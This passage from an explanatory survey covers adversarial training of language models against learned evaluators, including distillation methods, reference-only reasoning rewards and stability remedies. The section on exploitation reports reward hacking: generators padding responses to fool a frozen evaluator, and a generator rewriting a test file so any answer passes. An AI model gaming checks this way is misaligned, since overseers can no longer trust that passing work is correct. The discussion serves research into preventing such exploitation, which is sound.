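The results are weaker evidence about evaluators as a source of reward in general. Semeniuta and colleagues' generators had a single recurrent layer, and a weak generator seldom writes the good texts that a policy gradient needs to reinforce. High accuracy on one set of samples also did not make an evaluator a reliable source of reward on others. Scialom and colleagues cite detectors that recognise long machine-written articles about 97% of the time, yet their own evaluator could hardly distinguish the generator's most probable summaries from human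 ones. A stronger generator would produce more texts worth rewarding, and an evaluator with a better understanding of language might judge unfamiliar texts more accurately, but none of these experiments tested that combination at the scale of a modern language model.

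## What has the method achieved with large language models?

On some problems, large language models trained with a learned evaluator have done as well as those trained with a program that checks the answers. In open-ended chat, the gains over fine-tuning (likelihood training of an already capable model) are usually small.

### Stronger players and a simpler update

SeqGAN's two networks started from random parameters and had only the reference texts as training data. In the newer systems, the generator and the evaluator start as language models that can already write fluently and follow instructions. The generator produces some good texts from the first update, which a policy gradient can reinforce. The evaluator has already learned some arithmetic, code or medicine before this training starts, so it can judge more than word patterns.

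Most systems have also replaced SeqGAN's update with GRPO, which compares finished responses to the same prompt, often eight of them, and needs no rollouts from unfinished texts. For a 500-token response, generating 16 rollouts from each position would add about 2 million tokens, while a group of eight such responses takes 4,000 tokens in all.

### Learning from a teacher's texts

Distillation trains a generator to imitate a stronger model, called the teacher. The generator can learn directly from the teacher's token probabilities, but many commercial models return only text. In that case, developers normally fine-tune the generator on the teacher's responses, so it learns only from prefixes the teacher wrote.

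*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which also trains the generator on its own responses. The reference texts are responses from GPT-5-Chat, a chatbot model made by OpenAI. For a prompt $x$, the evaluator gives each response $Y$ an unbounded score $D(x, Y)$, and its training lowers the paired loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x, Y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(x, Y_{\text{generator}})\big)$$

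If the teacher's response scores 2.0 and the generator's scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20. With the scores swapped, it would be 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the evaluator does not have to put answers to easy and hard questions on the same scale.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the best possible evaluator under this loss. Its score is

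$$D^*(x, Y) = \log\frac{\tau(Y \mid x)}{\pi(Y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability for the response and $\pi$ is the generator's. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. That leaves the log-odds reward discussed earlier, so with an ideal evaluator, GAD would mainly discourage responses that the teacher would be very unlikely to write.

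Training starts with a warm-up of one pass through the data, which fine-tunes the generator on the teacher's responses and trains the evaluator with the paired loss. This warm-up serves the same purpose as SeqGAN's pretraining. Training then alternates between the two models, always using the generator's latest responses to train the evaluator.

The main test used prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model scored the generator's response and a reference response from 1 to 10, and the result is the generator's percentage of the combined score, so 50 means the two were rated equally. A Qwen2.5 generator with 14 billion parameters reached 52.1 with GAD and 50.6 with fine-tuning on the same texts. If the reference response gets 8 out of 10, those results correspond to about 8.7 and 8.2. Its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, but a slightly higher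 score from one judge does not show that the smaller model is better.

The human evaluation favoured GAD more clearly. In almost all comparisons, people preferred GAD's response more than half the time and the other response less than 30% of the time.

### How well the gains hold up

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with two generators and three judges, using the same GPT-5-Chat responses. The table gives averages over four sets of chat prompts.

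| Generator | Judge | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 |

GAD beat fine-tuning in every comparison, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. The three judges scored the same responses, but GAD's lead with the Qwen generator was 0.1 points under one judge and 1.9 under another. A lead of about a point from a single judge is therefore weak evidence of how large the improvement is, though the judges' agreement that GAD is better is more convincing.

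In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GAD on generators with 1 to 3 billion parameters. With GPT-5 as the teacher and the same number of passes through the data, GAD scored higher than fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 0.4 points on average. Both exceptions involved the smallest generator, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 42.57 on LMSYS-Chat with GAD and 43.04 with fine-tuning.

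The choice of teacher also mattered. Cui and colleagues repeated the test with Doubao-Seed-2.0 as the teacher, a model that reasons before answering and writes longer, more structured responses. On one set of prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator beat the reference response 46.0% of the time with GAD, compared with 9.4% with fine-tuning, but its average score rose only from 46.28 to 47.17. Many responses that were close to the reference must have gone from losing to winning. Since judges often give well-structured answers higher scores, some of that change may reflect presentation more than content.

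One reason for GAD's modest gains may be that the evaluator is trained on a different comparison from the one used to train the generator. The paired loss trains the evaluator to score the teacher's response above the generator's, but GRPO compares the generator's responses only with each other. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and two generated responses both score 0. The average loss is 0.127. If the generated responses instead score +1 and −1, the average loss rises to 0.181, even though the generator can learn from these scores and could not learn from two equal ones.

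Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average score, the loss is lowest when all the generator's responses score the same. In a full training run with a 3-billion-parameter generator, about 8.5% of the groups of responses to a single prompt had a score spread below 15% of the overall spread. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the evaluator's errors in those groups. With a 1-billion-parameter generator, doubling the number of responses per prompt lowered the share of such groups only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

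### Similar gains without an evaluator

*SODA* (2026) aims for the same improvements without adversarial training. It collects the generator's own responses once, before training, and teaches the generator to prefer the teacher's response to its own, so it doesn't need to train an evaluator. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons and scored 0.9 points higher on average.

This suggests that much of GAD's gain comes from contrasting the teacher's responses with the generator's, which does not require a judge that keeps adapting. But it does not settle which approach is better, because Ma and colleagues' more stable version of GAD gained 1.0 to 2.0 points over the original, about as much as SODA's lead. SODA's stored responses also become outdated as the generator improves, which could matter more in longer training or when the generator starts close to the teacher's level.

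Mathematics is a harder test for GAD, because a response can resemble the teacher's and still be wrong. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT-5.2-chat on maths problems, with the generator's extended reasoning mode off. GAD raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, from 24.2% to 27.5%. OVD, a method in which the teacher itself scores each of the generator's responses during training, raised it to 61.6%. On the other three competitions, GAD added between 2.4 and 7.0 percentage points and OVD added between 18.7 and 34.9.

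Hong and colleagues suggest that the generator started too far from the teacher, so the evaluator could easily tell their responses apart and gave similar scores to all the generated ones. The teacher's scores also carry information that GAD never receives, because a strong model grading a solution can detect a wrong step that appears in none of its own prewritten responses. With reasoning switched on, the generator already solved 70.4% of the AIME problems, and the methods were much closer, with GAD adding 0.2 points and OVD adding 1.3.

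### Reference answers instead of a verifier

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) shows that an evaluator trained only to recognise reference texts can teach a generator to answer correctly on some tasks, despite the poor maths result above. Its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains both models using only reference answers, without a program to check whether answers are right.

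The paper compares RAL with reinforcement learning on a verifier's rewards and with fine-tuning on the same references. The three tasks are multiplying four-digit numbers, working with chemical formulas, and Countdown-Code, a programming version of a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Verifier rewards | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | about 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
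| Countdown-Code | about 45% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

RAL slightly outperformed training with the verifier on the first two tasks and clearly outperformed it on the third, even though the evaluator can be wrong and the verifier can't. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* offers a possible explanation. If a generator solves a problem only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers will contain no right answer, and the verifier's rewards for those groups produce no update. A learned evaluator can still give some of those answers higher scores than others.

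Such preferences help only if they favour answers that are closer to correct, and there is some evidence that they do. On Countdown-Code, the evaluator never saw the verifier's output, but its scores still tended to fall as an answer's relative error grew, so it had learned part of what makes an answer correct.

Fine-tuning failed almost completely at multiplication, probably because it taught the generator to give the product straight away. Reinforcement learning lets the generator work through the calculation before answering, as long as the final answer scores well. On chemical formulas, fine-tuning did much better than either kind of reinforcement learning. A developer who already has reference answers would therefore do well to try fine-tuning first, since it is also simpler and cheaper.

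*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) had earlier reached similar conclusions with a method called RARO. Its evaluator compares the generator's answer with an expert's instead of scoring one answer at a time. On Countdown, RARO performed nearly as well as training with a verifier and better than other methods that don't use one. On general maths problems, it improved with scale much as verifier training does. It also beat all the alternatives at writing poetry, a task for which nobody can write a verifier.

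### What a larger evaluator can learn

RAL's success depended on the evaluator's size. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* reports that larger evaluators developed useful rewards faster on multiplication. On Countdown-Code, larger evaluators' scores also followed the size of the error more closely, and results depended on how long the generator and evaluator trained together.

This would be expected if the evaluator has to infer the rule behind the reference answers. The reference answer to 1,234 × 5,678, for example, is 7,006,652. A small evaluator may learn only that reference answers have seven or eight digits and no units. It would then reject obvious failures but give the same score to every number of the right length. To distinguish between those numbers, it must relate the answer to the question. It could start by checking the first digits or the last one, which would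 already score some wrong answers higher than others.

Size matters here in a way it could not in the experiments of 2016 to 2020. A recurrent evaluator trained on only a few thousand sentences had not learned arithmetic, so training it for longer could not have produced the same result.

### Grant abstracts that pass as real

RAL also trained a generator to write abstracts of research grants, a task with no single right answer. Experts took the generator's abstracts for real ones 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Language models acting as judges accepted only about 35% as real.

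The improvement of 11 percentage points is the better measure of what training achieved, because the untrained generator could already fool experts almost half the time. The language models were fooled less often, which shows that a generator can satisfy human readers while its text still differs from the references in recognisable ways that experts tend to miss.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, the generator had to discover from the evaluator's scores that the reference texts came from biomedicine. It did so when the evaluator was trained alongside it, and its abstracts remained varied. The experimenters measured variety by converting each text into a list of numbers and calculating how far apart the lists were. With a frozen evaluator, the generator instead moved towards a narrow template outside biomedicine.

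### Correct answers in a human style

*Right in the Right Way* combines a verifier with an evaluator in a method called VARL, which gives the evaluator's reward only to correct answers. The evaluator is a copy of the generator's base model with an added classification layer. The paper uses human demonstrations to preserve style when fixing bugs, to keep stories varied and human-like while improving their quality, and to discourage the generator from exploiting a flawed verifier.

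Programmers usually fix a bug with a small local change. A generator trained only on the verifier's rewards was the most accurate at fixing bugs, but it rewrote more of the code, which makes a patch harder to review even if it passes every test. Fine-tuning on human patches kept the edits small, but the generator was less accurate.

VARL kept accuracy high while making edits about the same size as a human's. When *Right in the Right Way* removed the verifier and trained the generator on the evaluator's score alone, the edits still looked human but fixed fewer bugs.

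*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* instead adds its evaluator's judgements of slices to the reward for a correct final answer. Using a language model as the evaluator improved accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems. Training an evaluator of the same size to judge slices brought further gains across the maths benchmarks, so a larger model cannot explain the difference. Training the evaluator alongside the generator improved the results again.

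The gains in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* are consistent with RAL's explanation of why it outperformed a verifier. Judging slices of a solution can distinguish sound reasoning with one mistake from nonsense, which checking only the final answer cannot do.

### Why RAL learned correctness and VARL's evaluator did not

In theory, an evaluator should train the generator to answer correctly in both cases. If every reference is correct, a wrong answer has zero probability among the references, so an ideal evaluator would score it zero. Such an evaluator would contain a perfect verifier. In practice, the result depends on which differences between generated and reference answers the evaluator detects first, and whether it ever detects the others.

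Suppose 90% of human patches are short, compared with 30% of the generator's. An evaluator that can judge only length gives a short patch a score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 and a long one 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. The generator learns to write short patches, whether or not they fix the bug. Once 90% of its patches are short, the same evaluator scores every patch 0.5, so the reward no longer favors one patch over another. Further progress would require the evaluator to predict what the code does when it runs, which is much harder than measuring a patch's length.

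Multiplication leaves less room for this kind of shortcut. Once the generator has learned to present its answers like the references, almost the only difference left is whether the digits are right. Each question also has only one right answer, whereas a bug can have many good fixes, and an evaluator may give a low score to a working patch because no human would have written it that way. Countdown-Code lies between the two, since it accepts several solutions, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* notes that correct generated solutions may differ from the references.

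The evaluators may also have differed in ability. VARL's evaluator starts from the same base model as its generator, so it begins with no better understanding of code. RAL's results improved with larger evaluators, and a small evaluator might have failed at multiplication too. Both the task and the evaluator changed between the two papers, so their results cannot show how much each contributed to the difference. Training VARL's evaluator-only version with a much larger evaluator would help separate the two effects.

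### Steering the evaluator towards reasoning

Changing an evaluator's training examples is one way to stop it from relying on style. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained evaluators on worked solutions. They labeled a generated solution as positive if its final answer matched the expert's, instead of labeling every expert solution as positive and every generated one as negative. The negative examples were generated solutions with a different answer and expert solutions that the researchers had inserted errors into.

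Both sides now include generated and expert text, so the evaluator can no longer solve the task by recognising the author. However, the method depends on comparing final answers, as a verifier does on a maths problem. The researchers describe it as free of external verifiers because the answers come from the demonstrations, but it does not show that an ordinary evaluator, trained to tell real text from generated text, would learn the same thing.

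Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the evaluator should score a solution only at the last token, at every 15th token, or at every token. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and MedReason consists of medical questions.

| Test and generator | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
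| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

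With the best option chosen separately for each case, the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. The large gains were all on GSM8K, and several of the others were smaller than the margin of error. The gains are also measured against fine-tuning, not the starting model. Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on solutions written by others can make it worse, so part of the gap may be damage that the learned reward avoided.

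Scoring only the last token was the best of the three choices in seven of nine cases. Scoring every token was unstable, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the evaluator's mistakes having more opportunities to affect the reward. In every version, their program averaged a solution's scores into a single number and gave every token the same advantage, so the experiment did not test giving each token its own credit.

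Unlike ScratchGAN's untrained generator, which needed a reward at every word to start learning, a pretrained language model already writes some correct solutions. It can therefore learn from one score per text, and more frequent scores help less.

The evaluator remains useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues had each generator write 16 solutions and returned the one the evaluator scored highest, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, came from the Qwen generator that had done so badly when trained with a score at every token. Its evaluator could still pick out better solutions from a fixed set.

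## How do generators exploit the evaluator, and what limits it?

A generator that trains long enough against a learned evaluator drifts towards texts that the evaluator wrongly scores highly, a form of reward hacking. Developers limit this mainly with a KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to its starting model, and co-training, which updates the evaluator on the generator's new texts.

### Why a frozen evaluator invites exploitation

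Even a perfect evaluator becomes a bad target once it stops learning. Suppose developers train an ideal evaluator against the starting model $\pi_0$, freeze it, and use its log-odds as the reward. These equal $\log(\tau/\pi_0)$, where $\tau$ is the distribution of the reference texts. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\tau(Y)}{\pi_0(Y)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$$

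*Escaping the Verifier* includes a proof that, for any reward $r(Y)$, the best generator is proportional to $\pi_0(Y)\,e^{r(Y)/\beta}$. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, which is smallest when the two are the same. Substituting the log-odds for $r$ gives

$$\pi^*(Y) \propto \pi_0(Y)\left(\frac{\tau(Y)}{\pi_0(Y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

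When $\beta = 1$, $\pi_0$ cancels and the best generator matches the references. A smaller $\beta$ raises the exponent above 1, which exaggerates every difference between the references and the starting model. In the earlier two-text example, the starting model writes A and B equally often, while their probabilities in the references are 0.8 and 0.2.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
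|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.999999 |

Developers often choose much smaller weights than these. *Escaping the Verifier* used 0.001, but it trained the evaluator alongside the generator. With a frozen evaluator and that weight, the odds of A to B would be a 603-digit number.

Setting $\beta$ to 1 solves the problem only in theory. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the correct value of $\beta$. The same formula also magnifies the mistakes a real evaluator makes. If a text's log-odds are too high by 3, the text becomes about 20 times too common relative to others when $\beta = 1$, and about 10 trillion times too common when $\beta = 0.1$.

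With an ideal co-trained evaluator, the reward fades as the generator improves. Once the generator writes A 80% of the time, the evaluator assigns both texts log-odds of zero, so the reward no longer favours either. The KL penalty then pulls the generator slightly back towards its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, training settles at a probability of 0.78 for A, close to the correct 0.80.

### Texts unlike any in the evaluator's training data

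The calculation above assumes that the evaluator scores every text correctly. In practice, the evaluator learns from the references and the starting model's output, and its loss contains no term for texts that appear in neither. If the references are somewhat longer than the starting model's texts, the evaluator may learn that longer texts are more likely to be genuine. Nothing in its training data prevents it from giving the highest score to a rambling text that is three times as long as any reference.

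A KL penalty discourages texts that the evaluator scores too highly, because the starting model rarely writes them. But the generator will still learn to write them whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Co-training addresses the evaluator's error. For example, if the evaluator overrates length, the generator starts to ramble. Its long texts then enter the evaluator's training data as examples of generated text, and the evaluator stops giving high scores for length.

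### Frozen and co-trained evaluators compared

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares GAD with a version whose evaluator is frozen after the warm-up. With the frozen evaluator, the generator began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With GAD's co-trained evaluator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

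*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* reports that 125 of 128 grant abstracts generated under a frozen judge converged on one theme. However, freezing was not the only difference between this judge and the co-trained one, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran a better-controlled test with an evaluator simple enough to inspect. It is a small classifier that receives only eight numbers about each response: its length, another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and the share of the response devoted to each of five topics. The references were GPT-5.1's responses to adult and child users, and each audience had a separate evaluator. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned on the same references.

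The frozen evaluator for adults had learned to favour length. With $\ell$ as the number of tokens divided by 2,048, its log-odds included the terms

$$2.57\,\ell + 2.75\,\ell^2$$

These two terms add up to 0.94 for a response of 574 tokens and 3.29 for one of 1,480 tokens. If nothing else changes, the longer response has about ten times the odds of being a reference. Length also interacts with the ratings, so its full effect varies between responses. The references averaged 532 tokens, so the longer response should have looked less like a reference than the shorter one.

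| Measure | Frozen evaluator | Co-trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the start (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
| Average length at the end (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| Chance that a reference outscores a generated response | 7.6% | 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen evaluator ended up preferring the generator's responses to the references more than nine times out of ten, but further training against it considerably lowered the generator's win rate from the 79.0% reached by fine-tuning alone. Training against the co-trained evaluator raised the win rate above 79.0%.

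The benefit of co-training depended on the generator having a shortcut to exploit. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the evaluator's inputs, the frozen version reached 83.7% and the co-trained version 84.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. When they kept length but skipped the fine-tuning, the generator's responses did not become very long with either evaluator. Judges comparing those two generators directly preferred the co-trained version's responses 53.4% of the time, which is too close to 50% to be conclusive.

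Hiding an exploitable feature from the evaluator can therefore work as well as co-training, but only if developers know which feature to hide. That is feasible with eight named inputs, but an evaluator that reads whole texts can learn to rely on length, formatting or a particular phrase without any developer choosing those features.

Updating the evaluator also helped when it judged correctness rather than the source of a text. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator receives a maths problem, a reference answer and the generator's solution. The generator's accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120 when the evaluator was fixed, but did not collapse in this way when the evaluator kept learning.

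Cooper's evaluator learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions. A rule-based checker identifies a correct solution, and a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. When the checker accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, but it accepts only 63% of correct solutions, often because it cannot parse the answer's format. This makes it a good source of positive examples but a poor reward. Cooper thus needs outside information about correctness, which an evaluator trained only to recognise references lacks.

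### Catching a generator that cheats a verifier

A learned evaluator can also limit the exploitation of a different reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a way to test this, using the number puzzle described earlier. The generator receives one file for its solution and another containing the test. It can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The flawed verifier checks only whether the test passes, while a separate exact check shows whether the solution is right.

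*Right in the Right Way* used this test on its method, VARL, which combines a verifier and an evaluator. The generator exploited the flawed verifier in over 96% of cases with a KL penalty, and in 1% with VARL's evaluator.

The formula for the best generator shows why a KL penalty offers little protection here. A pass earns a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. Honest solutions and cheats keep the proportions they had in the starting model. If that model is much more likely to rewrite a test than to solve a puzzle, nearly all passing answers will be cheats.

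In VARL, the evaluator's score counts only for answers that pass the verifier, a rule called gating. The evaluator also trains only on answers that passed, so it can't gain accuracy by recognising obvious failures and must learn other differences between those answers and the demonstrations.

Tampering with the test is one such difference, although 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. Suppose half of the generator's passing answers are cheats. An ideal evaluator that scores answers only on whether they cheat gives a cheat 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest solution 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, so honest solutions score almost four times as high. If the generator's rate of cheating fell to 10%, both kinds of answer would score 0.5 and the evaluator would no longer favor honest solutions. The generator in fact cheated less than the demonstrations did, which is a larger reduction than matching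 them would achieve.

The generator briefly exploited the evaluator at around step 30, shortly after the evaluator's 20-step warm-up. An evaluator can hardly learn to recognise an exploit before the generator has used it a few times, so some exploitation is to be expected even when co-training works.

### Keeping live accompaniment varied

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies the same idea to a generator that adds chords to a melody as someone plays it. The task reward measures how well the chords fit the melody. A generator can score well with a few safe chords, so reinforcement learning on this reward alone makes the accompaniment monotonous.

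The study addressed this by adding a second reward, $-\log(1-D)$, from an evaluator that compares whole chord sequences with those in a dataset. Chords that fit the melody but follow an unrealistic pattern therefore earn less reward. The variety of the chords returned to nearly the level of the dataset. The study also included sessions with musicians.

Because this method adds the two rewards, a realistic chord sequence that ignores the melody still gets some reward. VARL's gating would reduce that reward to zero, but gating needs a verifier that gives a clear pass or fail, and musical fit is a matter of degree.

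### Why two learners can circle each other

When the evaluator is trained alongside the generator, the reward keeps changing, and the generator may never converge. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) demonstrates this with a game in which the generator and the evaluator have one parameter each. Every reference is the number 0. The generator always outputs $\theta$, and the evaluator gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$.

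Suppose the generator starts at $\theta = 1$ and the evaluator at $\psi = 0$. To score 0 above 1, the evaluator makes $\psi$ negative, and the generator lowers $\theta$ to improve its score. By the time $\theta$ reaches 0, the correct value, $\psi$ has reached −1. Lower numbers still score higher, so the generator overshoots to −1. The evaluator then reverses its slope and the same thing happens in the other direction. Apart from a common factor that sets the speed, the parameters change at the rates

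$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta$$

so $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant and the two parameters circle the solution for ever. The paper also found stable cycles when the players took turns, as they do in most training programs.

Something similar may have happened with VARL on stories. When its evaluator read the raw text, the length of the generated stories swung during training. If the stories are too short, an evaluator learns to reward length, and it may keep doing so after they become too long.

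### Forgetting old tricks

An evaluator that trains only on the latest texts can also lose what it learned from earlier ones. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that the current generator can no longer produce its old output, so the evaluator no longer trains on it. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) measured the effect with images of handwritten digits. After the evaluator trained on a new batch of generated digits, it became much worse at recognising the previous batch as fake.

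A generator can reuse old exploits if the evaluator forgets how to detect them. Suppose the generator first earns reward with long responses, and the evaluator learns to reject them. The generator then switches to heavy use of bullet points. While the evaluator learns to reject those, its training data includes no long generated responses, and the parameters that recognised them change. Long responses then earn reward again, and the cycle restarts.

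*Escaping the Verifier* observed such a cycle with language models. Its method, RARO, uses an evaluator that compares the expert's answer with the generator's and can declare a tie. Training the evaluator only on the generator's current answers made its reward swing wildly after about 300 steps. The evaluator eventually rated every pair a tie, so the generator had nothing to learn from. On general maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator scored 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for fine-tuning, so forgetting erased the method's advantage over fine-tuning.

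### Replaying old texts

The most direct remedy is to keep old texts in the evaluator's training data. RARO takes half of its evaluator's examples from a store of all past answers and half from the current batch. VARL also mixes recent and historical samples. Wiliński and colleagues give equal total weight to the evaluator's original training data and to a store of recent responses. The generator still learns only from new texts, so its policy gradient needs no correction for old samples.

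Replay has a cost that the two-text example makes visible. If a share $\alpha$ of the generated texts in the evaluator's training data comes from an old distribution $h$, the ideal odds become

$$\frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{\tau}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha h}$$

The reward is now equal for A and B when the mixture matches the references, rather than when the generator does. If 10% of the texts come from the starting model, which wrote A and B equally often, the generator settles at a probability of 0.83 for A instead of 0.80. At 50%, matching the references would require a probability of 1.10, which is impossible, so the generator ends up writing only A. Drawing on texts from all stages of training reduces this bias, because later texts are usually closer to the references.

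In September 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed the same kind of remedy for GAD, called persistent negatives. Their evaluator compares the teacher's response with the generator's current and earlier responses to the same prompt. In the example above, the evaluator would keep rejecting long responses while it learned to reject bullet points, so the generator could not benefit from returning to long responses.

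To see whether this made the evaluator steadier, they measured how often it ranked the teacher's response above a fresh one from the generator.

| Evaluator's accuracy in one run | Current responses only | With persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Number of dips below 50% | 6 | 1 |
| Standard deviation over time (percentage points) | 8.7 | 6.8 |

A dip below 50% means the generator's responses were outscoring the teacher's, so the reward is least trustworthy then. Persistent negatives made these dips rarer but did not eliminate them. Each version also trained its own generator, so the steadier accuracy could come from a generator that changed less abruptly as well as from an evaluator that forgot less. The 1.0 to 2.0 point improvement in response quality over GAD is better evidence that the method is useful.

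### Holding the evaluator back

An evaluator can also learn too fast. If it recognises every generated text with near certainty, its scores saturate. Several systems therefore skip evaluator updates when the evaluator is far ahead of the generator. VARL bases this decision on the evaluator's accuracy, and the music study updates its evaluator only when the average adversarial reward exceeds 1.0. If all the sequences had the same score, a reward of 1.0 would correspond to $D = 0.63$, so the evaluator learns only while it mistakes generated music for real music.

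Under this rule, the evaluator is temporarily frozen while it skips updates, and the generator could exploit it during that time. But an exploit raises the generator's average reward, and updates resume once that average crosses the threshold. The generator can therefore gain from a new exploit only until then.

Lowering the evaluator's accuracy does not always help. In *TAD* (2026), which trains robot controllers to imitate a teacher's recorded behaviour, an evaluator with 99.8% accuracy brought no improvement, and neither did weakening it. An evaluator can tell teacher and student apart by features unrelated to success at the task, and making it less certain does not change which features it uses.

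RARO also limits the reward by letting the evaluator declare a tie. Once the generator's answers are as good as the expert's, an evaluator that must choose between them can only guess, which adds noise to the reward. After about 150 steps, RARO's evaluator declared a tie in around 70% of comparisons. Without the tie option, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 41.3% to 38.6%. It fell to 36.9% when the evaluator judged each answer without seeing the expert's.

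### Smoothing the reward

RAL computes its rewards with a running average of the judge's weights, a technique called Polyak averaging. After each update, the program might set the average to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the new weights, so a single unusual batch has little effect on the reward.

Averaging removes this kind of noise well but does not stop the circling described above. In the two-parameter game, a generator that follows a running average of $\psi$ reacts to even older information, and its path spirals outwards instead of staying on a circle. In RAL's experiments, the judge's accuracy still fell and recovered during training, and the share of grant abstracts that passed as real repeatedly dropped and recovered.

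A gradient penalty stops the circling in the simple game. It penalizes steep changes in the evaluator's score, which steadily shrinks $\psi$ and turns the circle into an inward spiral. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied this for image generators with a paired loss like GAD's. They proved that training with this loss does not always converge without a penalty, but does converge with one if it starts close enough to the solution.

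In theory, it is enough to penalise steepness in the evaluator's score around real images alone, but in a test with 1,000 kinds of image, training with only that penalty broke down early. With penalties around both real and generated images, the generator produced all 1,000 kinds. With the same penalties but an ordinary unpaired loss, it produced 693. Token sequences can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts to measure steepness, so a text version would have to apply the penalty to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the evaluator.

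### What no remedy guarantees

None of these methods ensures that training converges for a large language model. RARO was stable on maths, but on poetry the generator's and evaluator's rewards both oscillated. Quality scores on held-out prompts also oscillated, though they trended upward. When this happens, the result depends partly on when developers stop training, and choosing a good stopping point requires a measure of quality other than the evaluator's score.

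Stability would not guarantee a useful reward either. Cui and colleagues found that about 8.5% of response groups in GAD had almost no spread in their scores. This share was nearly the same early, midway and late in training, so continuing to train the evaluator did not reduce it. Adding a term to the evaluator's loss that spreads out the scores within each group brought the share below 2%, and the remaining groups consisted of eight identical responses. However, the added term does not ensure that better responses get higher scores.

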